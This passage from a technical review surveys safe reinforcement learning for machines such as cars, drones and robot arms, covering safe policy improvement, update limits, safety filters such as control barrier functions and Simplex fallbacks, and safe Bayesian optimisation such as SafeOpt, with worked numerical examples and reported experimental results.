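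On some of the five simulated benchmarks, these changes cut the data needed by a factor of about 100. But pooling lets one bad estimate affect many states at once. On three of the benchmarks, some policies did worse than the baseline, by a wider margin than under ordinary SPIBB, though a higher threshold reduced the problem.

These losses were still within the guarantee, which was very loose. With δ = 0.05, the tolerated loss in a simulated taxi task was about 2,895. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 200, it was about 41. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, that is more than the 40-point difference between winning every round and losing every round. With a threshold of 1,000, the tolerated loss was 19.

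SPIBB also inherits any dangerous behavior from its baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a safety constraint to the lower bound on performance. The engineer must list the unsafe states and specify which transitions are possible. The algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a range around each transition's probability, then calculates the risk of each action under the worst probabilities in those ranges. It removes actions that are too risky, including from the baseline.

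In 1,000 repetitions on each of four simulated benchmarks, this restriction mostly improved both average and worst-case results when data were scarce. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1 percent of policies with the restriction did better than the average policy without it. But the permitted risk was 20 percent in the other three benchmarks, and the calculation covers only risk from the current state onwards. A machine could therefore take several permitted risks in one run and exceed the limit overall.

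Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, keep the baseline where data are scarce, as SPIBB does, and add a test on data that weren't used to choose the policy. The algorithm finds the policies that look nearly as good as the best one. Where those policies choose differently from the best one, it abstains and uses the baseline. The resulting policy is used only if a conservative estimate of its improvement over the baseline, computed from the separate data, is above zero.

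In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the algorithm chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it improved on the baseline more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement did. However, each record was a single choice between giving and withholding a treatment, so the weights never had to be multiplied over many steps.

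### How fine-tuning can destroy a good policy

Engineers may also want to keep improving a policy after it has gone into use. A small change to a neural network's weights can alter its actions a great deal, so keeping each change small does not guarantee that any loss in performance will be small.

In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to use reinforcement learning to improve simulated robot arms that had learned by imitating demonstrations. On a tool-hanging task that requires several precise insertions, the starting policy succeeded about half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its success rate to zero within the first few evaluations. A penalty for straying from the demonstrations shortened the collapse but did not prevent it. Success stayed at zero for between a fifth and a third of the training budget, then recovered to 50 or 60 percent, about where it had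 started.

The team then moved the starting policy's weights one step in the direction that should have improved the policy, according to a well-trained value estimate. A step of 0.01% of the weights' overall size halved the success rate.

Their remedy limits the change in actions instead of the change in weights. After each episode, the algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the previous policy's in a fixed set of example situations. If they differ by more than a set amount, it scales the update back. The comparison is always with the latest accepted policy, so many small steps can still take the robot far from where it began. The following results, averaged over four repetitions, compare the same algorithm with and without the limit:

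| Task | Starting score | First 300,000 steps, with limit | First 300,000 steps, without limit | Final score, with limit | Final score, without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a tool | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen subtasks | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Precise insertion | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The limit made a difference during training that the final scores don't show. On the tool task, the version without the limit went about 400,000 steps without succeeding, while the policy it started from could have kept succeeding half the time. The other two tasks show that learning without the limit does not always lead to such a collapse.

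All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the method has no proven lower bound on performance. The limit also applies only between episodes. During an episode, the robot acts on a copy of the policy that keeps changing without this limit, and that copy could perform worse than the accepted policy, whose scores appear in the table.

### Limiting how far an update can go

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, study a learner that updates its policy while it acts. They limit the ratio between the new and old probabilities of every action. With a limit of 1.1, for instance, an action with a probability of 0.50 must end up between 0.45 and 0.55. They prove that no update of this kind can reduce the expected return if states and actions are finite and the learner knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than its current policy.

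A real learner has to estimate those values, so Delgrange and colleagues prove a second result for a learner that trains in a learned model of its environment. The real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term, which grows with the model's prediction errors and the length of an episode. The result requires the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to stay below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a common γ of 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1 percent of its value in one update. Each lower bound is relative to the previous policy, so small permitted losses could also add up over many updates.

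The practical algorithm discourages larger changes instead of forbidding them. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored better overall than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that similarly discourages large updates. None of the tests involved a physical machine.

Engineers usually choose the limit by trial and error. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) calculate it from the records of a policy already known to be safe in *Conformal Policy Control*. They cap each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe one, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two actions, and the safe policy takes the risky one 10 percent of the time while the new policy would take it 60 percent of the time. With β = 2, the cap is 20 percent, which becomes 33 percent after rescaling.

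The algorithm starts with a β small enough that the capped policy is nearly the same as the safe policy, then raises it. At each value, it uses importance weighting to estimate how often the capped policy would break a constraint, and adds a pessimistic allowance for the next, unseen case. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. The theorem bounds the average violation rate by this tolerance, plus an error that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. It does not guarantee a minimum return, and a bound on the average rate gives little information about the risk of any particular action.

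In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80 percent of the unrestricted policy's proposals soon broke the constraint. The restricted policy kept violations near the chosen level, and moderate restrictions led to slightly better designs, probably because fewer attempts were wasted. Another test used data about a robot arm, but the algorithm only chose which rows of a table to learn from and did not move an arm.

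*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits the network's weights directly. Before a policy learns a new task, the algorithm calculates a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the policy's preferred action is provably safe in every dangerous state of the old task (a state where some action is unsafe). After each update, the algorithm moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge. The engineer needs a complete list of the dangerous states, which restricts the method to small, discrete problems for now.

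The researchers tested the restriction on two grid games, repeating each experiment ten times. In the first, a policy learned to cross a frozen lake and then trained on a new map with the holes in different places. After unrestricted training, it never reached the goal on the original map and avoided the holes in 10 percent of runs. With the restriction, it never fell into a hole on the original map, and it learned the new map as well as with unrestricted training. In the second game, the policy had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After restricted training, it avoided every poisoned apple on the original task, but its score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with unrestricted training.

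## How can a trusted controller keep a learner out of danger?

A policy with a high average return can still choose an action that wrecks the machine. To enforce a safety constraint, engineers usually pair the learner with a controller they understand well enough to trust. This controller can take over when the learner's action is too risky. Engineers can also correct the action just enough that the controller could still bring the machine to safety, or limit the learner to choices they have checked beforehand. All three methods require knowing the states from which the controller can still do this.

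### Braking before a wall

The *safe set* contains only states from which some available controller can keep a constraint satisfied from then on. Suppose a car must not touch a wall. If it is one metre from the wall and driving towards it at 20 m/s, it has not broken this constraint yet, but no controller can prevent a collision, so its state is outside the safe set.

If the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s every second, a car travelling at v metres a second needs v²/10 metres to stop. With 2.5 metres left, the speed limit is:

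v = √(10 × 2.5) = 5 m/s

The safe set is every combination of distance and speed at which the car can still stop in time. A car that starts in this set and brakes fully stays in it, because its stopping distance shrinks as fast as its distance to the wall. Engineers call a set *forward invariant* under a controller if a system that starts inside the set always stays inside, so this set is forward invariant under full braking. If the car is already at the highest safe speed for its distance, accelerating would take it out of the set, so a safety filter has to block that.

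The calculation fails if the model is wrong. Suppose the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late and the model omits this delay. At 5 m/s the car covers half a metre before it starts to slow down and then needs another 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. The true speed limit is about 4.5 m/s, the solution of 0.1v + v²/10 = 2.5. A filter built on the first calculation would allow speeds between 4.5 and 5 m/s, all of which would end in a collision. When engineers do not know the delay or the braking force, they have to estimate the safe set from data.

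### Handing over to a fallback controller

The simplest arrangement is to switch between two controllers, as in the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A high-performance controller runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine gets too close to the edge of the safe set, the monitor switches control to a *fallback controller* that is simple enough to verify. The high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument relies only on the monitor and the fallback. Some machines already in service have guards that work the same way.

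The monitor needs a boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Reachability analysis* finds the largest safe set by working backwards from failure. It marks every failed state, then every state in which each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until no new marks appear. The unmarked states are safe. If engineers first simplify the machine to a finite list of states, they usually call the resulting filter a *shield*. For continuous states, the calculation soon becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables, and the hovering drone has twelve.

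A *predictive filter* avoids mapping the whole set of safe states. Before each action, it simulates that action followed by the fallback controller, and it allows the action only if the simulation ends somewhere safe. Suppose the car is 2.5 metres from the wall at 4.8 m/s and the learner proposes to hold that speed for the next 0.1 seconds. The car would then have 2.02 metres left and need 2.30 to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes immediately, while the car still has 2.5 metres. Checking only the current state would miss the danger, because the car can still stop from there.

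### Finding the smallest correction

Full braking is a drastic response if a slightly gentler use of the accelerator would have been enough. A *control barrier function* lets a filter make smaller corrections. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, h can be the spare distance:

h = (distance to the wall) − v²/10

The filter allows an action only if it satisfies the *barrier condition*:

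rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Alpha (α) is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Well inside the safe set, h is large and is allowed to shrink quickly. At the edge, h is zero and is not allowed to shrink, so the car cannot leave the set. A valid barrier function must also leave at least one permitted action in every state. Here, full braking is always permitted because it keeps h constant.

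If u is the car's acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes:

u ≤ 5 × (α × h / v − 1)

At 4 m/s and 2.5 metres from the wall, h is 0.9 metres. With α = 5, the car may accelerate by at most about 0.6 m/s². If the learner proposes 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.6, but it leaves gentle braking unchanged. With α = 1, the filter would already require braking at 3.9 m/s². A higher α therefore makes the filter step in later, which lets the car come closer to the edge before it has to brake hard.

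When an action has several components, such as four motor speeds, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_learner‖² subject to (rate of change of h under u) ≥ −α × h

The solution is the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal. With only one such constraint and no motor limits, a simple formula gives this action. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used the formula for a robot that sets its own velocity near an obstacle, where h is the gap to the obstacle. If α is 1 and the gap is half a metre, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the learner proposes 1 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter halves the approach speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

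The gap alone would not work as a barrier function for the car, because the brakes change the speed first and the distance only afterwards. Motors also have limits, so a badly chosen h may require an action that the machine cannot perform. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by allowing violations but penalizing them heavily, so that the filter picks the smallest violation available. Its method works in discrete steps and requires that h lose no more than a set fraction of its value in each one. The method was tested in simulation on balancing a pendulum and on controlling a car following other cars. Both systems stayed safe throughout learning, and the learner needed less data than without the filter.

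### Training a better backup

Finding a good h for a flying machine is difficult. One solution combines a barrier condition with a fallback controller. The filter makes the smallest correction that leaves the fallback able to rescue the machine. The learner's freedom then depends on how good the fallback is. If the car's fallback could brake at only 2 m/s², the speed limit at 2.5 metres would fall from 5 to about 3.2 m/s.

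Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train the backup policy itself. Once the aircraft is in a small region around steady flight, a simple linear controller provably keeps it there. They trained the backup policy to bring the aircraft into this region from elsewhere. An attempt that arrives safely after N steps scores βᴺ, with β below 1, and one that breaks the constraint or never arrives scores zero. The backup policy therefore learns to arrive safely and as soon as possible.

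The backup network does not have to be verified, because the filter simulates it from the current state at every control step and calculates how the learner's proposed action would change the simulated trajectory. If the trajectory would come too close to violating the constraint or to missing the steady region, the filter corrects the action. A poor backup therefore shrinks the safe set but does not invalidate the guarantee.

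Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a vertical loop whose top, at 3.5 metres, was above a three-metre ceiling. A conventional backup could rescue the aircraft from 60 percent of the relevant states, and a learned one from 84 percent. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5 and 69.3 percent. Both backups kept the aircraft below the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights, but the learned one cut the typical position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. A hand-built barrier function that could correct the thrust but not the rotation was also safe in every flight, but its error was 3.71 metres.

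The proof assumes that the engineers know the equations of motion exactly and that nothing random disturbs the aircraft. Yun and colleagues did not test the method on hardware, where an error like the 0.1-second brake delay could invalidate the proof.

### Offering the learner only safe choices

A filter is unnecessary if every action available to the learner is safe. For the hovering drone, a designer can keep the classical controller running the motors and let the learner adjust only the controller's gains. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, built a list of 81 gain settings and trained a network to pick one every 0.1 seconds.

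It is not enough for each setting to be stable on its own, because switching between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable. Tsai and colleagues therefore looked for one measure of error that shrinks under all 81 settings. They wrote it as V = zᵀPz, where z lists the drone's errors in position, speed and so on, and the matrix P sets their weights. The requirement is:

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every setting i

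Aᵢ describes how the errors evolve under setting i, and Q is a fixed positive matrix. If one P satisfies all 81 conditions and the planned path is smooth enough, no setting can push V above a certain level. The states below that level form a forward-invariant set regardless of the order in which the learner picks the settings, so even random exploration is safe. The drone never left this set in 700 simulated flights that started at various distances from its edge, including 100 in which the program chose settings at random.

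An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), gave each setting its own P. The error can then fall by one setting's measure while it rises by another's, so a switch may undo earlier progress. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (Zahed, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) made the drone keep each setting for a minimum time to prevent rapid switching. With a shared P, the proof doesn't require this minimum time.

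In undisturbed simulated flights, the learned choice of gains reduced the hover error by about 18 percent, from 1.3 to 1.1 centimetres, compared with the middle setting on the list. The researchers chose that setting in advance, so a better-tuned fixed controller might have narrowed the gap. They also trained a learner on 81 settings that were each stable but did not pass the shared test. This learner flew just as safely in undisturbed conditions, but when the sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, only 2 percent of its flights stayed safe, while all flights with the certified settings did. The missing certificate may not fully explain the difference, because the uncertified list also included stronger gains, which tolerate delay badly. The proof does not cover delays, and at 100 milliseconds none of the controllers was safe.

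Another way to limit the learner is *residual learning*, which adds the learner's output to the classical controller's command as a correction. If the correction is tightly capped, engineers can treat the learner as a disturbance of known size. For example, if a learner may change the car's braking by at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction, the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² in the worst case, and the speed limit at 2.5 metres drops from 5 to about 4.7 m/s. Without such a cap, there is no guarantee. Tian and colleagues tested residual learning on top of a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead in a model, carries out the first step and then plans again. In four simulated tasks, the combination failed in an average of 3.6 to 7.8 of the first 100 training episodes, while the predictive controller alone never failed.

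Their own method blends the two controllers by a different amount in each state:

action = β × (predictive controller's action) + (1 − β) × (learner's action)

The weight β starts close to 1 in every state, so the predictive controller has most of the influence at first. The learner's influence grows in states where, judging from the data, its actions would earn more reward. In the same four tasks, which included controlling blood sugar and a chemical reactor, this method had no failures in the first 100 episodes of any of its five repetitions. Its final return was higher than the predictive controller's.

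Blending has no safety guarantee like the one a shared P provides. The average of two safe actions can be dangerous. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average steers into the tree. The predictive controller also depends on the accuracy of its model. In the blood-sugar task, failures occurred when two of the simulated patient's parameters were both below about 40% of the values the controller assumed.

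### Do filters make a learner timid?

Engineers have long suspected that a filter limits how well a learner can perform, because it may block the best action. A learner that doesn't account for the filter may also keep proposing an unsafe action while the filter keeps overriding it. The machine then jerks back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run. By a perfect filter they mean one that changes an action only if the action could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Their argument treats the filter as part of the learner's environment:

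1. A policy that always acts safely passes through the filter unchanged and earns its usual return. The best return with the filter is therefore at least as high as the best safe policy's.
2. Whatever the learner proposes, the machine carries out only safe actions. The learner and the filter together therefore act as a safe policy, which cannot earn more than the best one.

The two returns are therefore equal. A learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find it in the filtered one. The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, the machine and the rewards do not change over time, and the filter stays on after training.

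The researchers tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks with walls, one of which also had pillars to avoid. A predictive filter, which relied on the fact that a stationary car is safe, allowed no violations in any of five repetitions. The filtered learner's final return matched or exceeded that of ordinary reinforcement learning. On the task that rewarded fast driving near the walls, it also learned faster, probably because it lost less time to crashes. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, allowed some violations. The researchers trained the fallback policy for both filters beforehand in simulation, and the violation counts cover only the driving policy's training.

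Real filters are usually stricter than a perfect one, and the theorem does not cover the extra strictness. If a cautious engineer assumes 4 m/s² of braking when the car can manage 5, the filter caps the speed at about 4.5 m/s, and learning cannot raise it. Such caution can also make control less accurate. Of Yun and colleagues' two backups, the one with the smaller safe set left the aircraft with more than twice the position error. The suspicion therefore holds only for filters that are stricter than necessary.

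### Can the learner do without the filter afterwards?

A learner that trains behind a filter may never experience a crash, so it may not learn to stop proposing dangerous actions. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a quadrotor policy that had trained with it, the share of safe flights fell from 100 percent to zero. A policy trained without the filter flew safely every time once the filter was added, but its tracking error was 41 to 45 percent higher than that of the policy trained with it.

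Yang and colleagues tried to teach the policy to manage without one. During training, their filter corrects unsafe actions, and the learner also loses reward whenever it proposes one. The penalty grows with the size of the correction. They compared the ingredients on a simulated task in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The figures are success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

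| Training method | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty, and adding the filter made a difference of less than one percentage point. That difference grew to about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter was more useful during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

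Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, using both the filter and the barrier terms, and ran it on the real robot without the filter. The robot slowed down or turned aside when its commands would have taken it into an obstacle. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. The researchers left out the filter because noisy estimates of the robot's state make one hard to use on the real machine, but this also gave up the guarantee. They did not measure a failure rate in these demonstrations, and the simpler simulated robot still failed about 7 percent of the time without its filter.

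### Why a safe learner can still be worse

A filter that prevents every collision is not enough to meet the never-worse requirement, because a machine can avoid collisions without doing its job well, as a parked car does.

Less extreme cases occur in the experiments. Tian and colleagues' blended controller never failed, but on two of the four tasks its return fell below the predictive controller's in some early episodes. Tsai and colleagues' drone stayed within its limits on altitude, tilt and sideways distance in all the following conditions, and so did the fixed controller. The drone had to arrive at a point just over a metre away by a deadline and then hover there:

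| Condition | Deadline met, fixed gains | Deadline met, learned gains | Hover error, fixed gains | Hover error, learned gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100% | 100% | 1.3 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 82% | 12.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| Wrong mass and motor strength | 20% | 22.5% | 3.9 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% | 100% | 1.4 cm | 1.3 cm |

In wind, the learner missed the deadline in 18 percent of flights, although it hovered more accurately when it arrived. With the wrong mass and motor strength, it hovered less accurately. The fixed gains were the better choice for arriving on time in wind, even though both controllers were equally safe.

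The filter can also push performance below the baseline. Suppose a skilled driver routinely approaches the wall at 4.4 m/s, which is below the true limit, but a cautious filter caps the speed at 4 m/s. The filter would override a learner that copied the driver perfectly, making it slower than the driver. Each override may lose even more time if the fallback stops the car completely, since the fallback only has to be safe and need not perform as well as the baseline.

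If the filter permits everything the baseline does, the best policy under the filter is at least as good as the baseline. Oh and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that a learner that converges to this policy will eventually do no worse than the baseline. The guarantee doesn't cover returns before convergence, which may take thousands of episodes. An owner who wants protection from both danger and poor performance therefore needs a separate performance check, such as the exploration budget from conservative bandits, to decide when the learner may run. The budget should count the return the learner earns with the filter on, because that is how the machine will perform.

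## What if the limits of safety must themselves be learned?

The filters described so far rely on a known model of the machine, including details such as the car's braking force. Without a good enough model, engineers must find the safe limits from data, and the machine has to run to produce that data. The learner must therefore predict how the machine will behave at an untried setting and estimate how wrong that prediction could be.

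### Predictions that carry an uncertainty

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function, such as the score a drone earns at each value of a controller gain. It assumes that similar gains earn similar scores, and a formula called the *kernel* sets how quickly this similarity fades as the gains get further apart. After a few test flights, the model predicts a score for every untried gain, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the tested gains.

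Suppose the hovering drone's height gain, Kp, is 1.0, and its owner wants to tune it without ever scoring below 180. Before any flights, the model predicts 180 for every gain, with a standard deviation of 20. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores at two gains, and suppose it is 0.9 for gains 0.1 apart and 0.81 for gains 0.2 apart. If one flight scores y and measurement noise is negligible, then for any other gain:

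predicted score = 180 + ρ × (y − 180)

standard deviation = 20 × √(1 − ρ²)

If the first flight, at a gain of 1.0, scores 200, the model predicts 198 for a gain of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 8.7. For 1.2, it predicts 196.2, with a standard deviation of 11.7.

### The SafeOpt loop

Using a model like this to search for the best setting is known as Bayesian optimisation. In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a version that tries only settings it has good reason to consider safe:

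1. Start from a setting known to be safe.
2. For every other setting, calculate a pessimistic estimate, which is the predicted score minus β standard deviations. A common choice for β is 2.
3. Admit only the settings whose pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold.
4. Among these, pick out the settings that might be the best, and those that could allow more settings to qualify if they score well. Test the most uncertain one.
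5. Update the model with the result and repeat.

In the example, the pessimistic estimate for a gain of 1.1 is 198 − 17.4 = 180.6, so SafeOpt admits it. The estimate for 1.2 is 172.7, so SafeOpt excludes it for now. Suppose the drone flies at 1.1 and scores 208. With this kernel, only the nearest test affects the predictions for higher gains, so the prediction for 1.2 rises to 205.2 and its pessimistic estimate to 187.8. SafeOpt now admits 1.2, while 1.3 remains narrowly excluded, at 179.2. If the flight at 1.1 had scored only 182, the pessimistic estimate for 1.2 would have fallen to 164.4.

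The threshold has to be lower than the starting controller's score. If the threshold were 200 here, no other gain would qualify as safe and the search could not begin. SafeOpt can therefore meet a never-worse requirement only if the requirement allows some drop below the starting score.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tested SafeOpt on a real quadcopter, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm tuned two gains of its position controller. It chose from 10,000 combinations, and the researchers deliberately included some certain to crash the drone. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly.

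SafeOpt first tried gains close to the starting ones, then spread out over the safe region, and finally concentrated on the most promising part. In 30 flights it never tried a combination that performed below the threshold, and its final gains gave a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, which was unstable.

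### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The quadcopter tests used β = 2, which is a rule of thumb. A version with a proven guarantee uses:

β = B + 4 × (noise level) × √(information + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here "information" is the most that the tests so far could have revealed about the function, δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, and B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness.

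Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how much the choice of β matters. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew. With β = 2, 2,862 runs broke the safety limit. When they used the formula to set β and gave it the correct norm, none did. When they set B to a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs broke the limit, although the formula was supposed to keep failures to 1 percent.

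An engineer could choose a very large B to be safe, but then SafeOpt may never admit a new setting. In a 2025 summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe write that they know of no way to derive a reliable B from ordinary engineering knowledge. Their alternative requires only a limit on how fast the score can change and a limit on the noise. It admits a setting if:

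measured score − largest possible noise − (steepest slope × distance) ≥ threshold

If the drone scored 208 at a gain of 1.1, with noise of at most 3 points, and the score changes by at most 150 points per unit of gain, then every gain up to about 1.26 is safe. Engineers can often estimate this maximum rate of change from physics or a detailed simulation. Another approach is to estimate B itself from the data and deliberately choose a high estimate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) provides a safety proof for this approach.

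### Danger without warning

Suppose a gain of 1.2 sets off an oscillation that crashes the drone at once, for a score of −100. The flights at 1.0 and 1.1 went well, so the model's pessimistic estimate for 1.2 is still 187.8. The slope rule would prevent this crash only if the engineer had allowed for a drop of 308 points over a distance of 0.1. But a slope that steep would limit each step to less than 0.01, so tuning would take a very long time.

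Something similar happened in a later quadcopter experiment, reported in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016). The team tuned a more sophisticated controller and at first defined safety by tracking error alone. Aggressive settings tracked well, so the algorithm classified them as safe. But they also amplified sensor noise, and the team stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

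They then added a second limit, which kept the drone's rotation below 0.5 radians per second. Fast rotation is a sign of oscillation that can appear before a crash. With both limits, the algorithm avoided the dangerous settings and found better ones by increasing the damping. In another test, the drone flew in a circle, and the algorithm used what it had learned at 1 m/s to raise the speed safely to 1.8 m/s. The crash shows that a floor on performance can't replace a safety constraint, and that a learned constraint needs a measurement that changes before the damage occurs.

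SafeOpt also struggles when there are many settings to tune. The first quadcopter test divided each gain's range into 100 values, which gives 10,000 combinations for two gains but a trillion for six. Fiedler and colleagues have a variant that avoids this grid and can handle somewhat more settings, but still far fewer than the thousands of weights a neural network can have.

### Learning how the machine moves

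A learner can model how each action changes the machine's state instead of scoring whole flights. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues used such a model in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) to expand a *region of attraction*. This is a set of states from which a policy always brings the machine back to its target without leaving the set.

Engineers prove that a region has this property with a *Lyapunov function*, v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The machine's energy is often a good choice. If v falls at every step from every state where v is at most c, a machine that starts in one of those states will stay among them and return to the target.

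The algorithm begins with a rough model of the machine, a policy that is stable near the target, and a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. It divides the states into a grid and checks this condition at each grid point:

highest plausible v after the next step < v now − margin

The margin covers the states between grid points. The algorithm finds the largest c for which the condition holds throughout the region that c defines. Within that region, it tries the action with the most uncertain outcome, as long as even the worst plausible outcome stays inside. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so the algorithm can improve the policy and prove that a larger region is safe.

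The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back beyond a certain angle. The initial model used too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the proven region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum never fell. However, the researchers again set β to 2, which gives a high probability at each state separately rather than for all states together. The grid also becomes too large for complex machines, as in reachability analysis. At 100 values per variable, the drone's twelve variables would need 10²⁴ points.

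The proof also assumes that the machine's behaviour changes gradually with its state and action. If a slight change in the policy could cause a very different motion, the learner could infer nothing about states just outside the region from measurements taken inside it.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) checks one planned path at a time instead of a whole region. At every step, the controller makes two plans that begin with the same action. The first pursues the task, and the second must return the machine to a small region where a backup controller can keep it safe. Because the model is uncertain, the controller predicts a range of possible states for each future step of the second plan. Every range must stay within the limits, and the last must lie entirely inside the backup controller's region.

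The range usually widens with every step, so an uncertain model lets the learner leave the region known to be safe only briefly. Engineers must also supply the backup controller. Koller and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole.

### Exploring without a map of the safe states

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) counts a whole policy as safe if its expected cost in an episode stays below a limit under every plausible model of the machine. For a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm ignores the task and runs the safe policy that should reveal the most about the machine. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest return. Exploring first matters because the best policy may lie outside the set that the learner can initially show to be safe.

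In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did. ActSafe's caution also led to a lower final reward. For navigation from camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. An untrained network cannot predict danger, so each learner first had 200,000 steps in which violations did not count. After that, ActSafe still broke the constraint at times, but much less than earlier methods did. The proof applies to the Gaussian-process version and limits only the expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

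A 2026 method makes the safety check fast enough to run at every control step. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, learn a model of this form:

next state = a(state) + B(state) × action

The functions a and B can be complicated, but the action enters only through multiplication, so a barrier-function filter can quickly find the smallest safe correction. Finding it took 0.44 milliseconds for a simulated drone, compared with 3.27 milliseconds using a model without this structure.

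The filter also needs an allowance for the model's errors. At each step, the algorithm records how far its prediction of the barrier condition was from what happened. It then sets a margin large enough to have covered most recent errors, and adjusts it as new errors come in. The researchers trained each version 100 times and counted a run as safe only if the machine never left its safe set during training:

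| Version | Safe runs, cart and pole | Safe runs, drone |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% |
| Filter without error margin | 19% | 0% |
| Filter with error margin | 100% | 98% |

The drone had to climb to three metres without exceeding a limit on height and vertical speed, while its model had the wrong mass and left out the wind. Without the margin, the drone exceeded the limit slightly in every run. The researchers chose a failure rate of 2 percent per step, which at 48 decisions a second would let the barrier condition fail about once a second. The drone therefore did much better than the theory guarantees. The team has not yet tested the method on hardware.

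### Staying close to a baseline

All these methods need a model that reliably estimates its own errors. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) relies on an existing controller instead. The learner first imitates this controller, storing each state it sees with the action taken there. It then adds a little random noise to those actions and keeps the changes that work better. If the machine reaches a state too far from every stored one, the learner treats that state as risky and the controller takes over.

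Without noise, the learner never improves. More noise helps it find new behaviour sooner but makes damage more likely. The simulated tasks included parking a car and hovering a helicopter. The method assumes that familiar states are safe and that the baseline can recover from unfamiliar ones. It gives no proof of safety for a state that is close to a stored one but on the wrong side of a cliff edge.

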